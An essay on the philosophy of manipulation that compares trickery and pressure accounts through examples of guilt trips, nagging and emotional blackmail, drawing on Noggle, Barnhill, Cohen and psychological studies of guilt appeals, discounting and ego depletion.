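# Pressure and Trickery in Manipulation: Guilt Trips, Nagging, Peer Pressure, Emotional Blackmail and Chatbots

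## Two kinds of manipulation, or one?

In everyday speech, manipulation is influence on people that uses neither honest argument nor force. The word covers misleading hints, flattery, guilt trips, nagging and threats to sulk. Until recently, philosophers seldom treated manipulation as a subject in its own right, and they still disagree about what, if anything, its many forms have in common. Much of the disagreement arises because some tactics trick people, while others seem only to pressure them until they give in.

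The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its revision of March 2026, begins with an invented pair. Tonya plans to do Y. Irving wants her to do X instead. He has already given her his reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten things he might try next, among them these six:

- He exaggerates the advantages of X and the disadvantages of Y.
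- He makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice (gaslighting).
- He makes her feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip).
- He convinces her that her friends will scorn or even reject her if she does Y (peer pressure).
- He nags her continually to do X.
- He makes it clear that if she does Y he will withdraw his friendship, sulk or become unpleasant to be around (emotional blackmail).

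If they work, exaggeration and gaslighting mislead Tonya about her options or her own competence. Nagging need not mislead her, since she knows what Irving wants and rightly expects him to keep asking. His threat to sulk is just as honest if he really would sulk. Guilt trips and peer pressure may or may not mislead her. Her friends may really be ready to drop her, or Irving may have made that up. She may feel guiltier than she should, or Y may be so seriously wrong that she ought to feel guilty, in which case it is doubtful that Irving manipulates her at all.

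People commonly call all six of these tactics manipulation. This is puzzling, because getting someone to believe something false and openly wearing her down seem like quite different ways to influence her.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Writers on manipulation usually compare it with two other kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving the person being influenced, the target, reasons to weigh. Coercion means making the target comply by force, or by a threat too strong for any reasonable person to resist. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate both with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work later. She can point out that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late hours would bring in more commissions, or she can offer overtime pay. In their view both are persuasion,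 since the staff can still decide that the extra money isn't worth it. If she threatens their jobs or puts a gun to their heads, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option.

The example also shows two ways of influencing a decision. The manager's argument about summer shoppers changes how the staff understand their options, while the overtime pay and the gun change the options themselves. Irving's exaggeration distorts Tonya's view of her options without changing them, whereas his threat to sulk makes one of them worse without distorting her view. In that respect, his threat is a milder version of the manager's. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation differs from coercion because it perverts the way a person decides and leaves her options alone. Taken strictly, his view would exclude emotional blackmail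 from manipulation.

Defining manipulation as all influence between persuasion and coercion would include too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression, though one smart outfit is poor evidence of what the applicant is like from day to day. This is influence without good reasons or threats, yet few people would call it manipulation. The same is true of showing smokers a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs that tells them nothing new.

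A definition of manipulation should help people tell which influences are manipulative, and it should help explain why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first task the identification question and the second the evaluation question. The answers constrain each other. If all manipulation is related to deception, it is probably wrong for the same reason deception is, but that reason does not apply to a nag who deceives nobody. The definition also matters in medicine, where ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. Whether a patient who agreed to treatment under pressure has validly consented may then depend on whether pressure alone can be manipulation.

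### The trickery account

Deception is the obvious model for manipulation, but it does not stretch far enough. An influencer can stir up jealousy or tempt someone off a diet without asserting anything false. The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed a broader account that keeps the idea of leading someone astray. He pictures the manipulator as working three psychological "levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting:

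- A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when, and only when, it is relevant to the situation at hand.
- A desire should agree with the person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- An emotion should be appropriate to the situation, and should make things stand out in proportion to their relevance.

On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, or fall further short than they already do. A state that falls short is a faulty mental state, and deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief.

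Noggle's example of manipulating belief is a swindler who poses as a police officer. The swindler tells his victim that he is trying to catch a dishonest bank teller, asks her to withdraw her life savings, and runs off with the money. Noggle's example of manipulating emotion involves three friends, Mary, Paul and Peter, who have planned a picnic. Some sadness is appropriate when Mary has to cancel, but Paul dislikes her and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Even if Paul tells no lies, the anger is faulty because it does not fit what Mary did.

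The example for attention involves no falsehood. Jill is worried that her employer may be planning a large lay-off. She and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds her of her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully into visiting his. Her worry may be entirely reasonable, but it has no bearing on the decision, and Jack brings it up to distract her from the things that do.

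An attraction of the account is that it does not condemn emotional influence as such. Suppose a speaker describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. The speaker works on the same levers as Jack, but does not manipulate, because the speaker is trying to move the listener towards the ideal. The picture of the smoker's lungs is not manipulative for the same reason.

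Noggle bases these ideals on what the influencer thinks would be true, relevant or appropriate for the target, by analogy with lying. Just as a person who sincerely says something false does not lie, a person who stirs up anger that he sincerely thinks fitting does not manipulate, though he may be doing something else wrong. Noggle therefore accepts that a child who sulks because he honestly thinks his wishes count for more than other people's is not acting manipulatively. Other defenders of trickery accounts, including Jason Hanna, judge the target's state by an objective standard instead.

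Sulking also raises a problem for the account. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns choosing, and it is her turn. Hansel sulks, which Noggle reads as playing on Gretel's sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than it warrants. That plausibly describes one kind of sulk. But Gretel might give Hansel's preference the weight it deserves and still choose the Chinese restaurant because she sees that dinner with a sulking man will be miserable. It is hard to find a faulty belief or emotion in her then, because Hansel's sulking has made the Lebanese restaurant a worse option.

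### The pressure account

On the pressure account, someone who influences another person by making refusal worse for them, short of coercion, manipulates them. In an early version, from a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best, but agrees to take it because refusing would be awkward and agreeing should improve their relationship. Most authors who write about manipulative pressure hold only that some manipulation takes this form, so they treat such pressure as sufficient for manipulation but not necessary.

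### Why open tactics also defeat the hidden-influence view

Concealment might seem a better candidate for the common feature. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits gaslighting and misdirection well, and it explains why people feel like puppets when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

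Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to reconcile with the view that manipulation must be hidden. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone will almost certainly notice. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that such tactics can still work on people who are well aware of them. Some theorists have suggested that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

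Susser and colleagues answer that open influence of this sort is not manipulation. They imagine friends who show off fine martinis to someone who shouldn't drink. On their view, the friends coerce him if he cannot resist, and persuade him with bad reasons if he can resist but drinks anyway. Either way, he knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so the decision is his own. Susser and colleagues treat open guilt trips the same way.

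The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, finds it implausible that manipulation must be hidden. He cites Moti Gorin's case of an employee who encourages a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again so that she will lose a promotion to him. He makes no secret of his aim, yet it still seems natural to say that he manipulates her. Klenk also has a more general objection. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride and the customer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman's conduct doesn't count as manipulation because the customer noticed it, even though the salesman behaved no differently.

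Susser and his co-authors have a partial reply, since they reserve "manipulation" for successful cases and speak separately of manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. This may answer the objection about the salesman, but not the one about the teenager, who hides nothing and is not trying to. It is also not obvious that a parent who buys the phone to get some peace has acted on a bad reason. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can still insist that nagging is not manipulation, but then their definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

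### Akrasia and the three possible answers

The parent might instead buy the phone while still thinking that he ought not to, rather than deciding that peace is worth the price. Philosophers call this akrasia (Greek for lack of self-control) or weakness of will, meaning free and intentional action against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a teacher who keeps watching television while judging that it is time to start grading papers.

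The judgement has to be an overall one. A diner who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, is not akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert all things considered. The person must also hold the judgement at the time of acting. If the teacher decides that the papers can wait until morning, and then watches television, she has changed her mind. And the action has to be free, which separates akrasia from giving way to an urge that nobody in that position could have resisted. Socrates denied that akrasia ever happens. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, thought it absolutely certain that it does. Many writers use "akrasia" and "weakness of will" interchangeably, although Richard Holton uses "weakness of will" only for a failure to stick to one's resolutions.

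Trickery and pressure may both count as manipulation because they share a mechanism. Noggle (2020) argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgment, and so both pressure and trickery get someone to make a mistake. A disjunctive definition would instead count an influence as manipulation if it is either trickery or pressure, without requiring any other common feature. A third option is to give up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a cluster of typical features, none of them necessary, which an influence may have to a greater or lesser degree.

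Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who defends a cluster account, each published a book on manipulation in 2025. Gabriel De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that the journal's September 2026 issue would include a debate between Noggle and Cohen, with commentaries by four other authors to follow in March 2027.

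## Guilt trips: the tactic that trickery explains best

Guilt trips fit the trickery account more easily than nagging or emotional blackmail does, because people can feel guilt that they don't deserve. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill gives the example of Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father Mike doesn't want her to go because he thinks she should save her money. Over a weekend, he tells her several times that if she goes to such a dangerous country, he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels very guilty and cancels the trip.

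Mike shows distress and ties it to Janice's choice, which makes it look as though she would be hurting her parents. She feels guilty and cancels to relieve the guilt. Mike doesn't have to lie. He may well be worried about Brazil, even though his real objection is the cost.

Real guilt trips often use material of this kind. Vangelisti and colleagues (1991) ran four studies of how people make each other feel guilty in conversation, and in the first they sorted the techniques into twelve types. The most common were reminding the other person of what they owe the relationship, listing sacrifices made for them, reminding them of the duties of their role, comparing them with someone else, and questioning them. People used guilt mainly to persuade. Someone could use most of these techniques while saying only what is true. For example, a father may really have given up a great deal for his daughter.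 If he tricks her, he does it through how guilty he makes her feel.

### Guilt that does not fit

Vance Kasten gave an early version of this analysis in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that manipulation occurs when what a person does differs in kind from what she intends to do because someone has misled her. Janice intends to right a wrong to her parents, but she actually gives up a holiday that wronged nobody. Many of Kasten's examples involve deception. In others, the manipulator causes an inappropriate emotion, such as guilt, so Kasten already took misleading someone to include more than giving them false beliefs.

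In 1995, Claudia Mills described manipulation as offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones. Her description fits if Mike argues that a loving daughter would stay at home, but it fits less well if he only sighs and looks ill. Noggle objected that some manipulators play on emotions without offering any reasons.

Noggle's 1996 account gives a standard for when an emotion is inappropriate, which Kasten's definition lacks. A negative emotion is generally appropriate when someone wants things to be a certain way and correctly believes that they are not. Each emotion also has its own conditions, which is why a cancelled picnic may call for sadness but not anger. For guilt, the obvious ones are that the person has done something wrong and that the guilt is in proportion to it. Janice has done nothing wrong if adults are free to take holidays that worry their parents. Even if she owes her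 parents some consideration, her guilt may be far too strong. It may also make her focus so much on their fear that she stops asking how dangerous the trip is.

Barnhill accepts most of this but thinks manipulation takes more than making someone's emotions fall short. She compares Janice with a fictional president whose adviser tells him that tough-looking decisions, including an invasion, will get him re-elected. Like Janice, who feels too much guilt about a holiday, the president has a faulty emotional response, since he feels too little guilt about starting a war. Yet the adviser seems to have advised him rather than manipulated him. Barnhill explains the difference by saying that excessive guilt typically works against a person's own interests, while excessive self-interest typically does not. She therefore adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically bad for her, or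 likely to be bad for her in the circumstances. Because the condition says "typically", Mike's guilt trip still counts as manipulation even if he is right that Janice needs the money.

The trickery account may not need this addition. The adviser believed what he told the president, and it was relevant to the president's chances. That may be enough to explain why it seems like advice.

### When the guilt is deserved

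Barnhill compares the guilt trip with a very similar conversation. Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike finds out, and over a weekend he keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill considers Janice's guilt appropriate, and so doesn't think Mike manipulates her.

The trickery account explains this difference well. The pressure account has more trouble with it, since Mike makes holding out about equally uncomfortable for Janice in both conversations. Its defenders could reply that the discomfort of deserved guilt comes from the wrong she did and not from her father, but that reply also depends on whether the guilt is deserved.

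Deserved guilt can still be part of a manipulative guilt trip. Suppose Janice had promised to be at her mother's seventieth birthday party and booked her flight to Brazil anyway. Mike wouldn't manipulate her by reminding her of the promise, because she should feel some guilt about breaking it. He would manipulate her if he tried to make her feel that she had abandoned the family, because that much guilt would be out of proportion. Or suppose he reminded her that she missed her grandmother's funeral years ago. Her guilt about the funeral may be entirely deserved, but it has no bearing on her trip to Brazil. Mike would be distracting her, as Jack distracted Jill by bringing up the lay-offs at her company.

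This leaves open whose standard determines how much guilt Janice deserves. Barnhill follows Noggle in using the influencer's own standards, so she has to stipulate that Mike himself thinks Janice's guilt is excessive. But many parents who guilt-trip their children are probably sincere. If a father sincerely believes that a good daughter never frightens her parents, he doesn't manipulate her by his own standards, just as the child who sulks in earnest doesn't manipulate anyone. On an objective standard like Jason Hanna's, he does manipulate her if his belief is wrong. That seems closer to how people use the word, but it means he could be manipulating her without knowing it.

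Noggle also admits that his standard makes manipulation hard to detect. He makes this point about anger, but it applies to guilt too. To tell whether Mike is manipulating Janice, an observer would need to know how guilty Mike thinks she should feel, how guilty he thinks she already feels, and what effect he expects his remarks to have. Noggle concludes that it makes more sense to encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to set up a system of blame and punishment.

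### When the target knows that the guilt is undeserved

Now suppose Janice sees what her father is doing. She knows she has done nothing wrong but feels guilty anyway, and she cancels the trip to make the guilt stop. Barnhill thinks such cases are not uncommon, and that people are often "lucidly aware" of how someone is working on their feelings even as they act on those feelings.

Some psychologists have held that guilt requires self-blame. Parkinson and Illingworth, in *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, tested this in three small studies of students. In one, 30 students kept a diary for two weeks of every time someone close to them blamed them for something. Twenty-five recorded at least one case of blame they considered reasonable and one they considered unreasonable. On a scale from 1 to 9, these students rated their guilt at 5.6 on average when the blame was reasonable and 3.4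 when it was not. Six of the 25 rated their guilt above the midpoint for unreasonable blame. The correlation between guilt and self-blame was 0.58 when the blame was reasonable, but only 0.11 when it was unreasonable.

In another study, 14 students each recalled two occasions when something bad had happened to someone close to them through no fault of the student's. They felt guiltier when the other person had blamed them. Their guilt correlated strongly with how much they wanted to make amends (0.76) and only weakly with how responsible they felt (0.14).

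The remaining study, with 22 students, varied self-blame and blame from others separately. Blame from others raised guilt only when the students did not blame themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt averaged 1.2 without self-blame and 6.3 with it. The students also said the hardest incidents to recall were those in which someone blamed them but they did not blame themselves. By their own report, then, people can feel guilty about things they know were not their fault, but the guilt is usually much weaker.

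Janice's guilt is faulty whether or not she knows it, so on Noggle's account Mike acts manipulatively if he means to produce it. But her guilt could lead her to cancel in two ways. It might distort her thinking, so that her parents' fear still moves her more than it should. Or she might give their fear its proper weight and decide that a holiday spent feeling terrible isn't worth having. The guilt would then be a drawback of going. This is a natural way to see guilt, and the chapter *Making Someone Feel Guilty* counts inducing it as an aversive act because it inflicts a bad feeling that most people try to avoid.

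We can tell these possibilities apart by imagining a pill that would remove Janice's guilt. If the guilt has distorted her thinking, taking the pill will seem to her like dodging something she owes her parents. If the guilt is merely a discomfort, she will take the pill and fly to Brazil.

If Janice would happily take the pill, her guilt is much like a headache. Mike could have got the same result with any equally unpleasant feeling, even an appropriate one, such as irritation at having to discuss the trip all weekend. She gave in because he made going to Brazil more unpleasant, which is pressure. The trickery account still counts what he did as manipulation because he induced a faulty emotion, but the fault in that emotion does not explain why she gave in.

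Her choice may even be sensible. Giving in is reasonable yielding when it is the best option left, counting the pressure as a real drawback of refusing. If she cancels while still judging that she ought to go, she acts akratically, meaning against her own better judgment.

### When there is no guilt at all

Janice might also feel no guilt. She expects that if she goes to Brazil, her father will bring it up at every family meal until Christmas, so she cancels the trip to keep the peace. Her belief about him is true and her annoyance is proportionate, so it is hard to find a faulty mental state in her.

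Noggle's 1996 definition may still cover Mike, because it concerns what the influencer attempts. If he tried to make Janice feel guilt that he knew she didn't deserve, he acted manipulatively whether or not she felt it. Barnhill uses "manipulation" only for influence that succeeds, so on her definition this guilt trip failed as manipulation, even though Janice did what Mike wanted. And if Mike knew that Janice was immune to guilt, and counted instead on her wish for a quiet life, he didn't attempt a trick.

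Barnhill has a separate category for some tactics that work by changing the target's circumstances. In another of her examples, a couple are discussing a family camping trip, and the partner who wants to go calls out to ask the children whether they want to. The children cheer, and the reluctant partner agrees to avoid disappointing them. Barnhill calls this manipulating the situation rather than the person, because it makes agreeing the right response. She considers it manipulation but says she has no single account that covers both it and the guilt trip.

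Like the camping case, Mike's threat of unpleasant family meals changes what Janice has to take into account. The same words from Mike, in the same tone, can therefore trick one daughter and pressure another.

### Joan's gifts

So far Mike has known what he was doing, but Joan, an example from the philosopher Kate Manne's 2014 chapter *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, may not. Joan feels that some of her relatives neglect her, and she showers them with lavish presents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne's account makes it plausible both that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this.

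This is awkward for Noggle's early view. He had argued for defining manipulation by the influencer's intentions and standards partly because people could otherwise manipulate without knowing it, and he thought nobody was better placed than the influencer to tell whether they were manipulating. If Manne is right about Joan, influencers can be wrong about this. A defender of the view could deny that Joan manipulates anyone, or could let unconscious intentions count, which keeps the definition but gives up the claim that manipulators always know they are manipulating.

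Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Marcia Baron requires an intention, but a weaker one than the intention to lead someone astray. In her view, manipulators need only aim to get the other person to do what they want while being reckless about the means, and they may be unaware of having that aim. If young children can be manipulative, it seems necessary to weaken the requirement in some such way, since they may be unable to form more complicated intentions. Similar questions arise about software.

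Joan's case also raises a problem unrelated to awareness. She thinks her relatives ought to pay her more attention, so she presumably thinks they deserve to feel guilty. On Noggle's standard, she could then plan the gifts to make them feel bad and still not count as a manipulator. Whether she manipulates them on an objective standard would depend on how badly they have neglected her and how guilty the gifts make them feel.

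People may be poor judges of their own guilt trips. In their second study, Vangelisti and colleagues found that people thought others were more likely than themselves to use guilt, which cannot be true of everyone.

### How well guilt works

The same study found that people are more likely to use guilt in more intimate relationships. Miceli (1992), in *How to make someone feel guilty*, describes making people feel guilty as a particularly effective way to exercise power over them in personal relationships. Parkinson and Illingworth's results suggest one reason. The students who felt guilty tended to be those who wanted to repair the relationship, and people usually have more to lose in a close one. Noggle thinks that genuine friendship depends on friends implicitly agreeing not to manipulate each other. If so, people are most inclined to use guilt in the relationships where it breaks such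 an agreement.

People also differ in how easily guilt moves them. Vangelisti and colleagues developed a short questionnaire that measures this and people's tendency to use guilt on others. Barnhill suggests that guilt trips exploit traits that people regard as weaknesses, such as low self-esteem or a readiness to feel too much guilt, although she adds that the trait may just be tender-heartedness.

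The experimental evidence on whether guilt changes behaviour comes largely from campaign messages, many of them about the environment. These messages are not necessarily guilt trips, since their audience may deserve some guilt. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 experimental studies, with 7,512 participants in total, that compared a guilt appeal with an emotionally neutral control. Across all outcomes, guilt appeals had a small effect of 0.19 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples; 95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). Results varied widely between studies.

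The appeals had a larger effect on guilt (0.46) than on intentions (0.29), attitudes (0.14) or behaviour (0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.16 puts the average person who received a guilt appeal ahead of about 56 per cent of the control group, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. It seems to be a good deal easier to make people feel guilty than to make them act on it, although the figure for behaviour rests on only 14 of the 127 effects in the analysis.

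Blaming people directly seems to work badly. Appeals that held the audience responsible for the harm had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for appeals that only described the suffering. The difference was at most marginally significant after Peng and colleagues adjusted for other features of the appeals. They suggest that people may accept that they caused something but reject the blame by justifying what they did or denying that it was bad. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, a news release about the analysis, adds that people might see direct blame as overly manipulative.

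Earlier reviews are consistent with this. O'Keefe compared five studies of milder and more explicit guilt appeals and found that the more explicit ones persuaded less. Turner and Rains found that guilt appeals made people angry as well as guilty. A guilt trip may therefore be most likely to fail when the influencer implies that the target is to blame, because an accusation gives the target something to dispute.

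Appeals that recommended a way of making amends did better than those that did not (0.22 against −0.20), though only three studies left the recommendation out. A guilt trip always includes such a recommendation, which is to do what the influencer wants. Nearly all the studies measured the effect immediately, and the only one that waited more than a week found practically none (−0.03). Mike had a whole weekend to repeat himself, and a guilt trip that goes on long enough is hard to tell from nagging.

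## Nagging: does pressure work through weakness of will?

A teenager wants a new phone, and her father has said no. She keeps asking for days, at breakfast, in the car and at bedtime. She says nothing false, since she does want the phone and will go on asking. She doesn't suggest that he owes it to her, so guilt plays no part, and he knows what she is doing. In the end he buys it.

The trickery account has trouble with this case because the father may have no faulty belief, desire or emotion. Robert Noggle's solution is that the fault lies in the father's choice instead.

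### The Mistake Account

The solution first appeared in Noggle's 2020 article on pressure and trickery. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, then built a general theory on it, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. The argument has four steps:

1. Manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against their own better judgement.
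2. An akratic choice is a mistake.
3. Trickery works by giving the target a faulty mental state, which is also a mistake.
4. So pressure and trickery both work by getting people to make mistakes.

The first step is the controversial one. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, reconstructs the reasoning behind it. Suppose the teenager cannot persuade her father that he ought to buy the phone. She can still change what he gains by buying it or loses by refusing. If she offers enough in return, such as looking after her little brother all summer, buying the phone becomes his best option and they have struck a bargain. She coerces him if she instead makes refusing so terrible that buying it becomes the least bad option. Either way, it is rational for him to do what she wants.

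Manipulative pressure, as Noggle defines it, does neither of these things. It consists of either "non-optimalizing incentives" for complying, which are too small to make complying the best option, or "non-coercive disincentives" for refusing. If refusing is still the better option, someone who gives in has chosen the worse one. Noggle concludes that such pressure "can only succeed when the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good".

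This reasoning depends on what "non-coercive" means. If it means that refusing remains the better option, the first step is true by definition, but any pressure that changes a close decision is then coercion, even a few extra evenings of nagging. If it means only that a reasonable person could resist the pressure, which is closer to the usual meaning, mild pressure can sometimes make giving in the best option, so a person who gives in need not be akratic.

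The 2020 article also describes manipulation slightly differently from the book. In the article, manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. This fits nagging poorly, because the teenager is trying to get a phone. She probably doesn't care whether her father gives in against his better judgement or because he has decided that some peace is worth a phone. In the book, manipulation is influence that works through a mistake, so the teenager doesn't have to aim at one. But whether she manipulates her father then depends on why he gives in.

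### Why relief tonight can win

People sometimes choose what they themselves think is the worse option, and a common explanation is that they give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. Noggle relies on this explanation to some extent. The publisher's description of his book mentions the tendency to choose a lesser good when it is immediately available, and Cohen summarises Noggle's view of akrasia as choosing what is convenient at the moment over what the reasons best support.

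Psychologists and economists often describe this bias with a formula for hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what something is worth when it arrives, D is the delay before it arrives, V is how much it counts now, and k sets how steeply its value falls with delay. The example below uses invented figures and sets k = 1 per day, so anything a day away counts for half its full worth.

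Suppose the father expects an especially bad evening of nagging next week. Refusing to buy the phone is worth 100 to him, but he won't feel the benefit until four days after that evening. Giving in brings relief worth 40 that same evening.

| Days before the evening | Relief from giving in | Benefit of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
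| 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |

A week ahead, refusing is worth 8.3 and relief 5, but on the evening itself relief is worth 40 and refusing 20. The order switches about 40 hours beforehand, when both are worth 15. It switches because the formula gives extra weight to things that are very near. If both options lost the same percentage of their value with each day of delay, the one worth more a week before would still be worth more on the night.

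People can resist this pull. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting can itself motivate a kind of self-control, in which people treat a present choice as a prediction of their later ones. Suppose the father expects eleven such evenings in a row, each with a new request, and believes that whatever he does tonight, he will do on all of them. The discounted values then add up to 123.5 for refusing every time and 120.8 for giving in every time. With only ten evenings, giving in has a slightly higher total. The possibility of resisting matters for Noggle's argument because giving in counts as akrasia only if the father could have held out.

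### Is it really akrasia?

The table shows a reversal of preference, which may not be akrasia. If the father's opinion about what is best changes along with the figures, by the evening he thinks buying the phone is best, and he has changed his mind, like the teacher who decides that her grading can wait until morning. Peijnenburg's *Shaping your past selves*, a commentary on Ainslie's work, distinguishes two forms of akrasia and calls one "broad, apparent, or diachronic" (spread over time). A father who abandons last week's view is akratic in this broad sense at most.

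Noggle needs the discounted figures to describe how strongly each option pulls on the father, while his judgement still follows the full values of 100 and 40. On the evening, the father still thinks he should refuse, but he buys the phone because relief pulls on him twice as strongly as refusing does.

Some philosophers would deny that this can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for R. M. Hare, the special function of evaluative judgements is to guide conduct, so such a judgement entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" On a view like his, a father who buys the phone either could not help himself or did not fully judge that he ought to refuse. There would then be no akrasia for nagging to exploit, so Noggle's first step holds only if Hare is wrong, as Davidson and many others think he is.

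The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is also less clear than the formula. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) had people choose between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one, first well in advance and again when the smaller sum was due. People who changed their minds were about as likely to switch to the larger sum as to the smaller one, whereas the formula predicts that most would switch to the smaller.

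*Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* attributes much apparent impatience to people's uncertainty about which choice is best for them. When a decision is complicated, they treat different delays as more alike than they are, which can make their choices look like hyperbolic discounting. A father who is uncertain in this way would not be acting against his judgement, because he wouldn't have a settled one.

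These findings count against the formula more than against Noggle's view. He needs only the weaker claim that people sometimes take a nearer good while knowing it is the lesser one. But the findings are a reason not to assume that every parent who gives in and regrets it acted against their better judgment.

### Wearing down the target

The formula also leaves out the most obvious feature of nagging, its persistence. If relief were worth 40 every evening, the father would give in on the first. One explanation for the delay is that the nagging doesn't bother him much at first, but the longer his daughter keeps at him, the more he wants her to stop. With the figures above, he holds out as long as relief is worth less than 20.

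Michael Cholbi proposes that pressure works by weakening the target's self-control. He drew on the theory of ego depletion, according to which self-control uses up a limited resource, so that people resist temptation less well after resisting it for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his suggestion that depleted targets may form faulty intentions, which don't reflect their considered values. Each "no" would then make the next one harder for the father, until he decided to buy his daughter a phone he doesn't really think she should have.

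This would bring nagging under the trickery account more directly. A faulty intention is a faulty mental state, so a defender of that account could add intentions to its list of beliefs, desires and emotions. The father would not need to be akratic in the strict sense. If his judgement had given way along with his resolve, he might think at that moment that buying the phone was best.

Cholbi published his proposal in 2014, before two large replications weakened the evidence for ego depletion. In the usual experiment, people who have just done one task that demands self-control do worse on a second than people whose first task was easy. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported an effect of 0.06, from 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants.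 Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

These experiments did not test nagging, since the tasks took minutes and no one repeatedly made the same request. A parent may well give in after three weeks of nagging because he is tired, irritable or short of sleep. Cholbi's basic point still stands if any of these states weakens people's hold on their values, but the evidence for it is then mostly everyday experience.

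### Is an akratic choice always a mistake?

*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (Sebo 2014) gives a reason to doubt Noggle's second step. It argues that doing what you yourself think is worse can be rational, even though it appears to be a mistake by definition. If people have somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations, they can do what they think is best for "part of me" while acting against what they think is best for "me". The father might buy the phone for the sake of his exhausted self, who has to get up at six, while believing that his life as a whole would go better if he refused.

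Noggle could reply that the mistake he means is failing by the more comprehensive standard, which the father still does. This reply works only if the comprehensive standard takes precedence over the partial one, which is plausible when the choice affects the rest of someone's life, but perhaps less so when it concerns one evening.

Another difficulty arises when the target's judgement is poor. Suppose the daughter walks home alone after dark and really does need a phone, but her father has convinced himself that she doesn't. If he gives in through weakness of will, he acts against his own judgement but does what he actually has reason to do, so by that standard buying the phone is not a mistake. Nomy Arpaly, whose work Noggle cites in the 2020 article, has argued that acting against one's best judgement can be more rational than following it.

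So Noggle has to say whose standard makes a choice mistaken. In 1996 he used the influencer's standard to decide whether a belief or emotion was faulty. That won't work for nagging, because the daughter thinks buying her a phone is an excellent idea. An objective standard would miss cases where the father's own judgement is poor. Using the target's judgement gives Noggle the result he wants, but if he kept the influencer's standard for trickery, "mistake" would mean one thing for trickery and another for pressure.

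Cohen doubts that giving in to disproportionate pressure is always a mistake. He argues that social life is full of pressures, and that a well-adjusted person is ready to yield to some of them even when yielding doesn't seem quite rational. Such a person has cultivated a readiness to be swayed at the right moments, and isn't calculating how much energy to spend on resisting. This readiness includes some doubt about one's own judgement and some trust that other people see things they can't explain just then. A father who never let his children move him beyond what their arguments justified might be a worse father.

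This seems right about the disposition but does not settle individual cases. A readiness to believe what people say is also healthy, but liars exploit it to give people false beliefs. Noggle can likewise say that a father makes a mistake when he yields and buys something he shouldn't, even if his willingness to yield is healthy.

### When giving in is the better choice

So far the father has thought that he ought to refuse. Now suppose that refusing is still worth 100 to him, but his daughter will nag for 21 more evenings unless he gives in. He correctly expects this, and he gives later evenings the same weight as earlier ones. Each evening of nagging would make him 6 worse off, for a total of 126. Refusing would leave him 26 worse off than buying the phone, so he buys it.

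The father has no false beliefs and acts on his own judgement, so he is yielding reasonably, not from weakness of will. According to the Mistake Account, his daughter has therefore not manipulated him. But she did the same thing as the other teenager, only for longer, and many people would still say that she manipulated her father into buying the phone.

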